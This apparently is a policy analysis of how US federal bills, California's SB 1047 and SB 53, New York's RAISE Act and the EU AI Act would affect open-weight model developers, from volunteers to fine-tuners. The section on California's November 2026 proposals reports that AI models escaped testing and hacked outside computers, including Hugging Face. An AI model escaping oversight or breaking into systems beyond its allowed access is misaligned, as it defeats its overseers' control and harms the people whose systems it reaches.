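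### Two Senate bills

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill never passed, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

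Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938) in September 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to test advanced models. The AGORA database still listed it as proposed when it collected the text in February 2026.

| | S.5616 (2024) | S.2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, accessible in the United States, and either general-purpose or built for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Any AI system trained with over 10^26 operations |
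| Who is a developer | Anyone who develops, trains, fine-tunes or creates a covered model | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" one for use in commerce |
| What the developer submits | Notice, results of its own evaluation, reports on testing and security, and more on request | On request: code, training data, weights and details of training |
| Who decides | An under secretary of commerce, who may prohibit release | The Energy Secretary runs the programme but has no stated power to refuse |
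| Time limit | 90 days for a review, then 5 to report the result | None |
| Appeal | A second review, and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each within 90 days | None |
| Does publishing weights count as deployment? | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |

Both bills define deployment as any release outside the developer's custody, and both name open-source release as an example. Releasing an open-weight model would therefore count as deployment even if the model did not meet the stricter definition of open source.

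S.5616 resembles a licence, but the developer would not have needed approval before releasing a model. The under secretary could choose whether to review it, and the bill did not require the developer to wait for the review to finish. A later prohibition could still take effect if a company put a model on its own server the day after sending its notice, but it would come too late if the nonprofit laboratory published its weights that day. The bill let the Commerce Secretary set timelines by regulation, and a secretary who wanted the reviews to be effective would probably have imposed a wait on open models. The 90 days would have started only when the under secretary accepted the notice, which might be later than the day it arrived.

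The bill included some of the safeguards that the encryption cases suggest. It let officials prohibit a model only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and it required them to explain the decision and meet a deadline. But appeals went to the under secretary's superior, and the bill did not provide for a prompt court hearing in which the government would have to prove the danger.

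Under the 2025 bill, a developer may not deploy a model unless it participates in the testing programme and gives the Energy Department the information it requests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no formal power of oversight, but calls the combination of compulsory information and fines a de facto regulatory scheme. The bill does not define "participate". The department could treat a developer as participating once it had signed up and supplied its files, or only once the tests were complete. Since the tests have no deadline, the second reading would allow the department to delay a model's deployment indefinitely without refusing it.

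Hawley and Blumenthal presented the bill as a way to gather evidence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Hawley's aim of keeping Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The Energy Secretary would have had to propose a permanent system, including licensing requirements, within 360 days, so the programme could later have led to a true release licence.

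### The three developers under the Senate bills

Neither bill would have covered the volunteer group's model. The group would have needed about 43 times as much training compute to reach 10^26 operations. S.5616 might still have affected the group in one way, because it would have required American cloud companies to check their foreign customers. A member abroad who rented computers for the project would have had to give a name and the location of use.

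The nonprofit laboratory exceeds the threshold and would have had to comply with either bill. Under S.5616, it would have had to follow government standards for testing and security during development, run the official evaluation, and submit the results. The bill allowed a federal standards agency to offer technical help. If the under secretary prohibited the model and the laboratory requested a second review and then an appeal, the process could take 280 days even if the laboratory filed each request immediately.

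The result would have depended largely on how officials treated safeguards. The bill's test was whether a developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the dangers. An open model without dangerous abilities could have passed. If a model had such abilities, officials would have had to either accept safeguards that they knew people could remove or prohibit the release.

The bill also measured risk against what a person could do without any covered model, whereas marginal risk is measured against what people can already do with existing models. A laboratory therefore could not have relied on the fact that people could already download a foreign model with the same abilities if that model was also above 10^26 operations. On paper, the bill applied to foreign models that users in the United States could reach, but Senator Dick Durbin had observed at the 2023 hearing that an American agency would have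 no power over what arrived from abroad.

Under the 2025 bill, the laboratory might have found the submission easier than a closed company would, because it was about to publish its weights and code anyway and had no trade secret to protect in them. The open-ended wait would have been the larger problem. If the laboratory published without complying, fines at the minimum rate would exceed its $120 million training budget after 120 days.

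S.5616 would have been hardest on fine-tuners. It expressly counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, however little fine-tuning they did. Someone with a $1,000 project would have had to implement the standards, run the evaluation and notify the office, just like the laboratory that built the original model. The bill had no provision letting fine-tuners rely on the laboratory's earlier evaluation. If people had published only 20 derivatives of covered models a day, a tenth of the recent rate for Qwen, the office would have received about 7,300 notices a year. The bill authorised $50 million to run the office. Even if officials had ignored most of the notices, fine-tuners would still have had to do the tests.

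Under the 2025 bill, whether the rules cover someone who fine-tunes a model depends on whether fine-tuning "substantially modifies" it. An official might reasonably call the change substantial if it removed the model's refusals, even though fine-tuning used only a tiny share of the total compute. The fine-tuner would need legal advice to decide, and the minimum fine for a single day would be a thousand times the cost of the project, so many people would not upload anything.

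A high compute threshold protects volunteers who train their own modest models, but not those who adapt someone else's large model, unless the law also limits who counts as a developer.

### Who would write the rules

At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the regulation. He feared rules with "so much burden that only the big players can do it", which would keep out small developers and achieve little else. Altman said in the same exchange that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He also saw some benefit in only a few providers at the frontier, because the government would have fewer to watch.

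Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* compares an AI licence to licences for radio spectrum. A licence holder has "a golden ticket denied to others" and so has a reason to defend the system. The essay contrasts the few giant companies that own the most powerful models with the many developers who rely on smaller, freely available ones.

Critics often treated Altman's testimony as an attempt to shut out competitors, but his later position complicates that account. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate and warned against badly designed rules that would slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI may have changed its mind or adapted to a different government. Either way, regulatory capture can happen without anyone planning it, because officials who design tests for the newest models will need help from people who understand them, and most of those people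 work for the largest developers.

Supporters of licensing proposed ways to limit regulatory capture and protect new entrants. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework required strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. The 2024 model bill went further. It would have barred the regulator's senior officials from owning AI stocks and disqualified anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from those posts. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger of capture and wanted to apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models. S.5616 stated that new requirements should not keep out new entrants.

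These answers deal better with corrupt officials than with well-meaning ones who trust familiar companies. Under the 2024 model bill, officials would have to consider an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation" when scoring an application. As thezvi admits, that could lock out newcomers. A volunteer group with no money and no track record would lose points before anyone looked at its model. Published tests with a fixed pass mark, which are closer to the S.5616 approach, leave less room for such favouritism, though companies could still influence what the tests contain. The later discussion of testing costs covers evidence on whether regulation has concentrated other industries.

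Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, raised a different objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. In his view, a regulator who insists on such a guarantee will end up restricting who may have the model, and the companies and governments that keep full access can then use it without the limits they set for everyone else. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, Howard thought, this would concentrate power dangerously and attract the people most eager to abuse it. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open, so that society as a whole could study the technology and defend itself.

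Howard's objection holds even if every official is honest and competent, so it is harder to answer with better rules for staff. Supporters of licensing can reply that training costs already limit frontier development to a few organisations, and that openness helps attackers as well as defenders. If one person can use a model to cause a pandemic, careful use by a million others cannot offset the harm. Outside audits, incident reports and access for independent researchers would also reduce the secrecy that worried Howard.

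The strength of each side's case depends on the kind of harm. Broad access to good models plausibly helps defenders against fraud or propaganda, and the case for a licence there is weak. Vaccines and other defences against biological weapons take much longer to deploy than a model takes to download, so broad access, Howard's remedy, offers less. Of the two Senate bills, S.5616 limited its evaluations to weapons and cyber risks, while under the 2025 bill the Energy Department would also look for threats to competition, labour markets and civil liberties. The wider list gives officials more reasons to keep testing and established companies more subjects they could lobby on.

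### Monitoring open weights without restricting them

In July 2024, between the first model bill and S.5616, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights for the time being. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked the department for a report on powerful open models. Meyer and Tsang (2024) note in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* that the order was concerned with models of tens of billions of parameters, a size that includes the volunteer group's. The NTIA received more than 330 public comments, most of which supported open models.

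NTIA considered restricting the weights or simply accepting and promoting openness, but chose to monitor the risks while building the capacity to respond. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) stressed that open weights let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals build on earlier work. Its reasoning on risk rested on uncertainty. In the report, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA found that capabilities were hard to predict and that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions.

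The agency did not rule out future restrictions. Meyer and Tsang describe a cycle in which the government would collect evidence, evaluate it and then act, possibly by limiting access to certain models. They contrast this with California's SB 1047, which was then awaiting the governor's decision and would have put duties on developers before they trained a model.

Monitoring would burden volunteers and fine-tuners far less than the other proposals, because the government does the work. It also does not assume that a large model is dangerous. However, NTIA acknowledged that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous ability, which would be too late to restrict any with open weights.

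The government would have more warning if a closed model reached a dangerous ability first. Officials could test that model and decide what to do about open ones before an open developer caught up. For this to work, developers of closed models would have to let officials test their models early, and the agency would need to settle in advance which results would justify a restriction.

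## California and New York: from SB 1047 to disclosure laws

In July 2024, when NTIA advised against restricting open weights, California's legislature was close to passing much stricter rules than NTIA advised. Its bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to test for severe dangers, hire auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish information. New York then adopted its own version, the RAISE Act.

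### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it in August. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

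Because the cost test used market prices, donated machine time counted at what it would have cost to rent. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation, so no later regulation could have brought a $2 million project under the bill. The cost test would also have exempted larger models as computing became cheaper. At the nonprofit laboratory's price of 10^18 operations per dollar, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If that price halved, a developer could use twice as many operations and stay outside the bill.

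The duties began before training, when a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a few comparable disasters. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General.

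Under SB 1047, the developer had to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. The bill combined this safety framework with an outside audit, but no official had to approve the release. The developer had up to 30 days after release to submit its signed statement of compliance.

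The annual audits would have started in 2026, with no stated end date. A laboratory that published one model and moved on to other work could have had to keep paying auditors for years. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

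One clause of the bill would have voided contract terms that waived or shifted this liability in exchange for access to a developer's products. Most open-source licences disclaim all liability, but that disclaimer would not have protected a developer from such a claim.

### Changes made for open-source developers

The version Wiener introduced had no cost threshold. It could also cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the model was likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As with the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, better training methods could eventually have brought a volunteer group under the rule.

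In June 2024, the threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 operations with no cost test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Legislators later added the $10 million test. They also reduced the state's role. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzes the March version, describes a new state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. The final bill created a nine-member board to approve changes to the thresholds, with one seat for the open-source community.

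The most important change for open weights narrowed the shutdown requirement. The bill as introduced defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivative models, and did not clearly limit it to computers that the developer controlled. Nobody who publishes weights could meet that duty. The final text limited a shutdown to training, models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". It also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the developer had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not those on other people's computers.

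The rest of the bill did not have the same limit. The duty to use safeguards and the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk applied to derivatives no matter who controlled them. The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards". In practice, an open-weight developer would have had to test a version of its model with the refusals removed.

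SB 1047 did not clearly cover cheap fine-tuning, the usual way to remove a model's safeguards. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a $1,000 fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer could have argued that it owed no safeguards against harm from one. The Attorney General could have answered that the original model had materially enabled the harm, and a court would have had to choose between the two readings.

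### Whether the bill would have banned open release

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would cripple open-source development. Her main example was the shutdown duty, which she thought would make programmers reluctant to build on a model that somebody might later delete. In response to the bill, Jeremy Howard repeated his earlier objection that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm. He thought a law regulating the release of models, rather than their use in products, would in practice end open release of the models it covered.

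Wiener replied that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's possession and that developers owed only reasonable care. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that he called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made. That defence is weaker for a nonprofit laboratory, which may not have made those commitments and has fewer people to carry them out.

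Li's objection does not apply to the final text, which left downloaded copies alone. Howard's is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on what the model can do. If the nonprofit laboratory tested its model with refusals removed and found that it gave little help with weapons or cyberattacks, it could have published the weights, so SB 1047 did not ban open release of such a model.

If the tests found a serious danger, the claim is close to correct. A hosting company can reduce risk with filters and monitoring, but the laboratory could have relied only on measures that still work after the weights are downloaded, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. If those measures failed to bring the risk down to a reasonable level, the laboratory could not lawfully have published the weights, even though a company might have offered an equally capable model through a server.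 Supporters of the bill would say it was meant to prevent such releases.

The bill also did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find somewhere other than in a covered model. The laboratory could have pointed to a textbook or a smaller open model below the thresholds but, as under S.5616, not to a rival's open model above them.

Uncertainty might have stopped more releases than the rule itself, because nobody would have told the laboratory in advance whether its remaining risk was unreasonable. If the whole $120 million budget went on computing, the laboratory faced a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a second, plus damages. A large company could take that chance, but a cautious nonprofit board might have kept a lawful model private. For developers who spend more than $100 million, SB 1047 is therefore better evidence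 that regulation favours large companies than that it bans open weights.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to CalMatters, he argued that it would curtail innovation. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This reasoning could work against small developers, because a law that followed it might drop the size thresholds that kept volunteers out of SB 1047.

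### SB 53 and the transparency report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their draft, CalMatters reports, recommended outside evaluation of advanced models and protection for whistleblowers. It also suggested encouraging companies to disclose risks to developers who make their own versions of a model. Such disclosure would help fine-tuners who cannot run specialist tests.

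Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder than SB 1047, and legislators weakened it further before it passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest requirements from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

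SB 53 as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as persons who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The law has no cost test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly covers publishing weights. Sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, so collaborators can exchange unfinished weights without writing a report.

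For developers that are not large, the report need only give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A model card that includes these facts is enough. The developer does not have to test the model, assess its risks or wait for anyone to read the report.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing certain crimes without human supervision, or escaping control. The transparency report must summarise the company's risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. The framework has to cover security for "unreleased"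 weights, so open-weight developers do not have to protect weights they have already released.

SB 53 therefore places few burdens on a nonprofit, but it also produces little information about risk. The law would not require a small organisation to run any tests before publishing even the most dangerous open model in the world. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges part of this problem, noting that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

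Both kinds of frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The duty would apply if a catastrophic risk materialised through a downloaded copy of an open model. But it begins when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not require developers to monitor how people use copies.

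Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a report breaks the law but doesn't risk that fine. An employee can still sue it, because the whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of any size.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to guard against others misusing their models. SB 53 creates no such downstream liability. This helps anyone who publishes weights more than the shorter paperwork does.

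Reports from open-weight developers are hard to track because SB 53 does not create a public register. Developers publish transparency reports on their own websites, often inside a model card. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only with anonymous, combined figures, which may never show how many incidents involved open weights.

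AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, borrows from SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That pattern has favoured small developers so far, although practices routine for a large company can still be new and expensive for a nonprofit.

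### New York's RAISE Act

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. It also reports that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's online code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force, though SB 53 is.

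The original RAISE Act covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The amendments replaced this with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law therefore covers developers that exceed 10^26 operations for $100 million or less, whom the original would have excluded.

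The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's transparency report requirement almost word for word and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, giving a frontier developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A nonprofit with no one on call at weekends may find that hard to meet, although the penalties again apply only to large developers.

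A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the programme's running costs. The statement names the company, its owners and its contacts. Without a current statement, the company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The filing is still a notice, because the law gives officials no power to refuse it over a model's risks.

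The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only for their academic research on AI. An independent nonprofit doing identical work gets no exemption. The state office that runs the programme may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, and the law does not limit that power to large developers, so the nonprofit could later have to file a longer report without a new vote in the legislature.

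Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's law. Hugging Face would not owe a report for every large model on its site, so it has no reason under this law to turn away volunteers' uploads.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
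|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties for large developers | No separate tier | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Due before or at release | Protocol, tests and safeguards; no release if risk is unreasonable | Short report; large developers add risk assessments and a framework | Same as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
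| Outside audit | Every year | None required | None required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shutdown capability | For copies the developer controls | None required | None required |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

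### The three developers under SB 1047 and SB 53

Neither measure covers the volunteer group, which is far below the compute threshold. Its $2.3 million of machine time is also far below SB 1047's cost threshold.

SB 53 covers the nonprofit laboratory because it uses more than 10^26 operations. The laboratory must publish a model card with the required facts, report any critical incident it discovers, and comply with the whistleblower protections. It does not count as a large developer unless it has a very rich affiliate. SB 1047 might not have applied to it at all. If the laboratory paid market prices for computing and spent more than $20 million of its $120 million on other things, such as salaries and data, its compute cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it. Otherwise it would have needed the protocol, the tests, the annual audit and the signed statements.

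SB 1047 would not have covered the fine-tuner, because the project fell far below the bill's separate threshold for fine-tuning. That threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, while the project used 10^21 operations and cost $1,000. The bill did not count the laboratory's training compute toward the fine-tuner's total.

SB 53 is less clear because its definition of a frontier model counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the threshold includes both, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the compute cumulative. A hobbyist who read only those passages could reasonably conclude that a $1,000 fine-tune of the laboratory's model needs a transparency report.

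The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading. It covers a person who trained a frontier model only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The fine-tuner's model is a frontier model, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations behind it, but the fine-tuner personally used about a hundred-thousandth of the required amount. On this reading, which fits the wording better, the original compute counts toward the model's total but not the fine-tuner's, so the fine-tuner owes no report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which uses the same words. An official statement confirming this would save small developers from parsing two definitions.

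This reading leaves a gap for large models. If one laboratory trains an open model with 5 × 10^25 operations and a second continues the training with another 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But neither laboratory used more than 10^26, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to report on the model. Counting inherited compute for everyone would close the gap but also cover the hobbyist who spends $1,000. SB 1047 handled this better because its separate threshold for fine-tuning could cover a second developer who made a very large change and exempt one who made a small change.

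By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider the views of the open-source community and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. Only the legislature can make the changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to carry out SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

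### California's proposals of November 2026

Pressure for stronger rules grew in 2026 after AI systems escaped from tests and broke into outside computers. In August, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier.

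The resulting report came out on November 18, and Newsom's office summarised it in the announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

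None of the recommendations in the announcement's summary sets separate terms for open weights. They are proposals and do not yet bind anyone. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

The announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies" in one place and "all AI developers" in another, but it ties independent oversight to "powerful" models. The effect on small developers depends largely on what "all" means. A law that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations would leave out the volunteer group, but without a threshold the group would need independent tests it could not pay for.

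The testing would probably be done by independent verification organisations, private auditors licensed by the state. Newsom's September order told agencies to speed up work on SB 813, a recent law that sets up a framework for these auditors. The nonprofit laboratory could hire one before publishing its weights, but testing throughout deployment is poorly suited to open-weight models, because the laboratory could have its original file retested each year but not the thousands of versions other people had made from it.

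An emergency shutdown order raises the problem that legislators faced in the first draft of SB 1047. If the order applied to downloaded copies, nobody could lawfully publish a covered model's weights. Limiting it to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047's final text did, would keep open release legal, but any effective check would have to come before publication.

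## The European Union's AI Act and its open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models trained with about 10^23 operations or more, a thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53. This covers models that volunteers can train, including the volunteer group's. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for these models began to apply a year later. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from some of the duties, unless the model is in the Act's top class, models with systemic risk.

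The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How the Act classifies a model

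The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers cannot easily check this, so the Commission uses an indicative test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. However, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose under the Act, and a model below the threshold still counts if its abilities are unusually broad.

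The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the threshold after deciding that some of its smaller example models, trained purely for research by academic groups and nonprofits, did not represent the models the Act should cover. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

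The second threshold is 10^25 operations used in training, above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Developers can estimate their compute with the usual formula of six times parameters times training tokens, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%. For the 10^25 threshold, the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, including any samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing and exploratory experiments that produced only knowledge.

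The guidelines also include the compute used to train the original models in a merged model's total, although merging itself takes almost no computing. If someone averages the weights of two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations each, the result has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 and passes the systemic-risk threshold.

### What the exemption removes

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties for providers of ordinary general-purpose models. The open-source exemption removes three of them, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

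| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
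| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

The developer must write technical documentation covering the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and keep it up to date. A volunteer group might manage that, but appointing a representative could be harder for a group outside the EU, because it must do so before release and may be unable to sign the contract if it is unincorporated.

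To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover the types of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what others need to run it in their own systems. A good model card could contain all of this information. The developer does not have to publish the training code or data, so the exemption is much easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

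The copyright licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires further permission once a product has a certain number of users. Terms like those on Meta's Llama models would therefore probably fail.

The guidelines are less clear about whether a licence can include safety terms. One passage allows no restrictions on use apart from attribution and sharing on comparable terms. Another allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A volunteer group with no lawyer would be safest with a standard licence that has no such restrictions, so a law meant to promote safety gives the group a reason to leave safety terms out.

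The developer also may not charge for the model. The Commission counts several indirect arrangements as charging, such as requiring users to buy support or offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid advertising. Developers may still sell optional services and premium versions. Donations are on neither list. Requiring personal data for access also counts as charging, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A group that required an e-mail address for its newsletter before each download could therefore lose the exemption.

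### What an exempt developer still has to do

The exemption leaves two duties in place because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright. The developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content using the Commission's template, which came out in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

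EU law lets copyright holders opt out of having their work copied for data mining, and a developer's copyright policy must provide for finding and respecting those opt-outs. The developer has to do this while collecting the data. A group that learns of the rule only at release can still write a policy quickly, but it cannot easily remove a newspaper's articles from a trained model. A group that downloaded a ready-made dataset also depends on whatever checks the people who compiled it carried out.

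The training summary should be easier to write for volunteers who work in public than for a company that treats its data as a trade secret. Ai2, which already publishes its data, would mainly have to describe it in the required format.

### Fine-tuned and merged models

The Act calls the developer who has these duties the "provider", and anyone who modifies a model could in principle become the provider of a new one. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier below that level normally has no duties under these rules. A modifier above it becomes a provider, but the documentation, copyright policy and data summary need only cover the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and its provider must also meet the heavier duties.

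The test covers a case that SB 53 misses, in which one laboratory trains a model and another trains it further. If the first uses 5 × 10^25 operations and the second adds 6 × 10^25, the second has used 120% of the original compute and must comply. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test now and describes it as mainly a rule for the future.

A series of smaller modifications could each stay below the one-third threshold. If four developers in turn each added 30% of the base model's compute, the final model would have used more than twice as much compute as the base model, but none of the four would have exceeded the threshold. The Commission could still decide that one of them had significantly changed the model's capabilities, because the threshold is only indicative.

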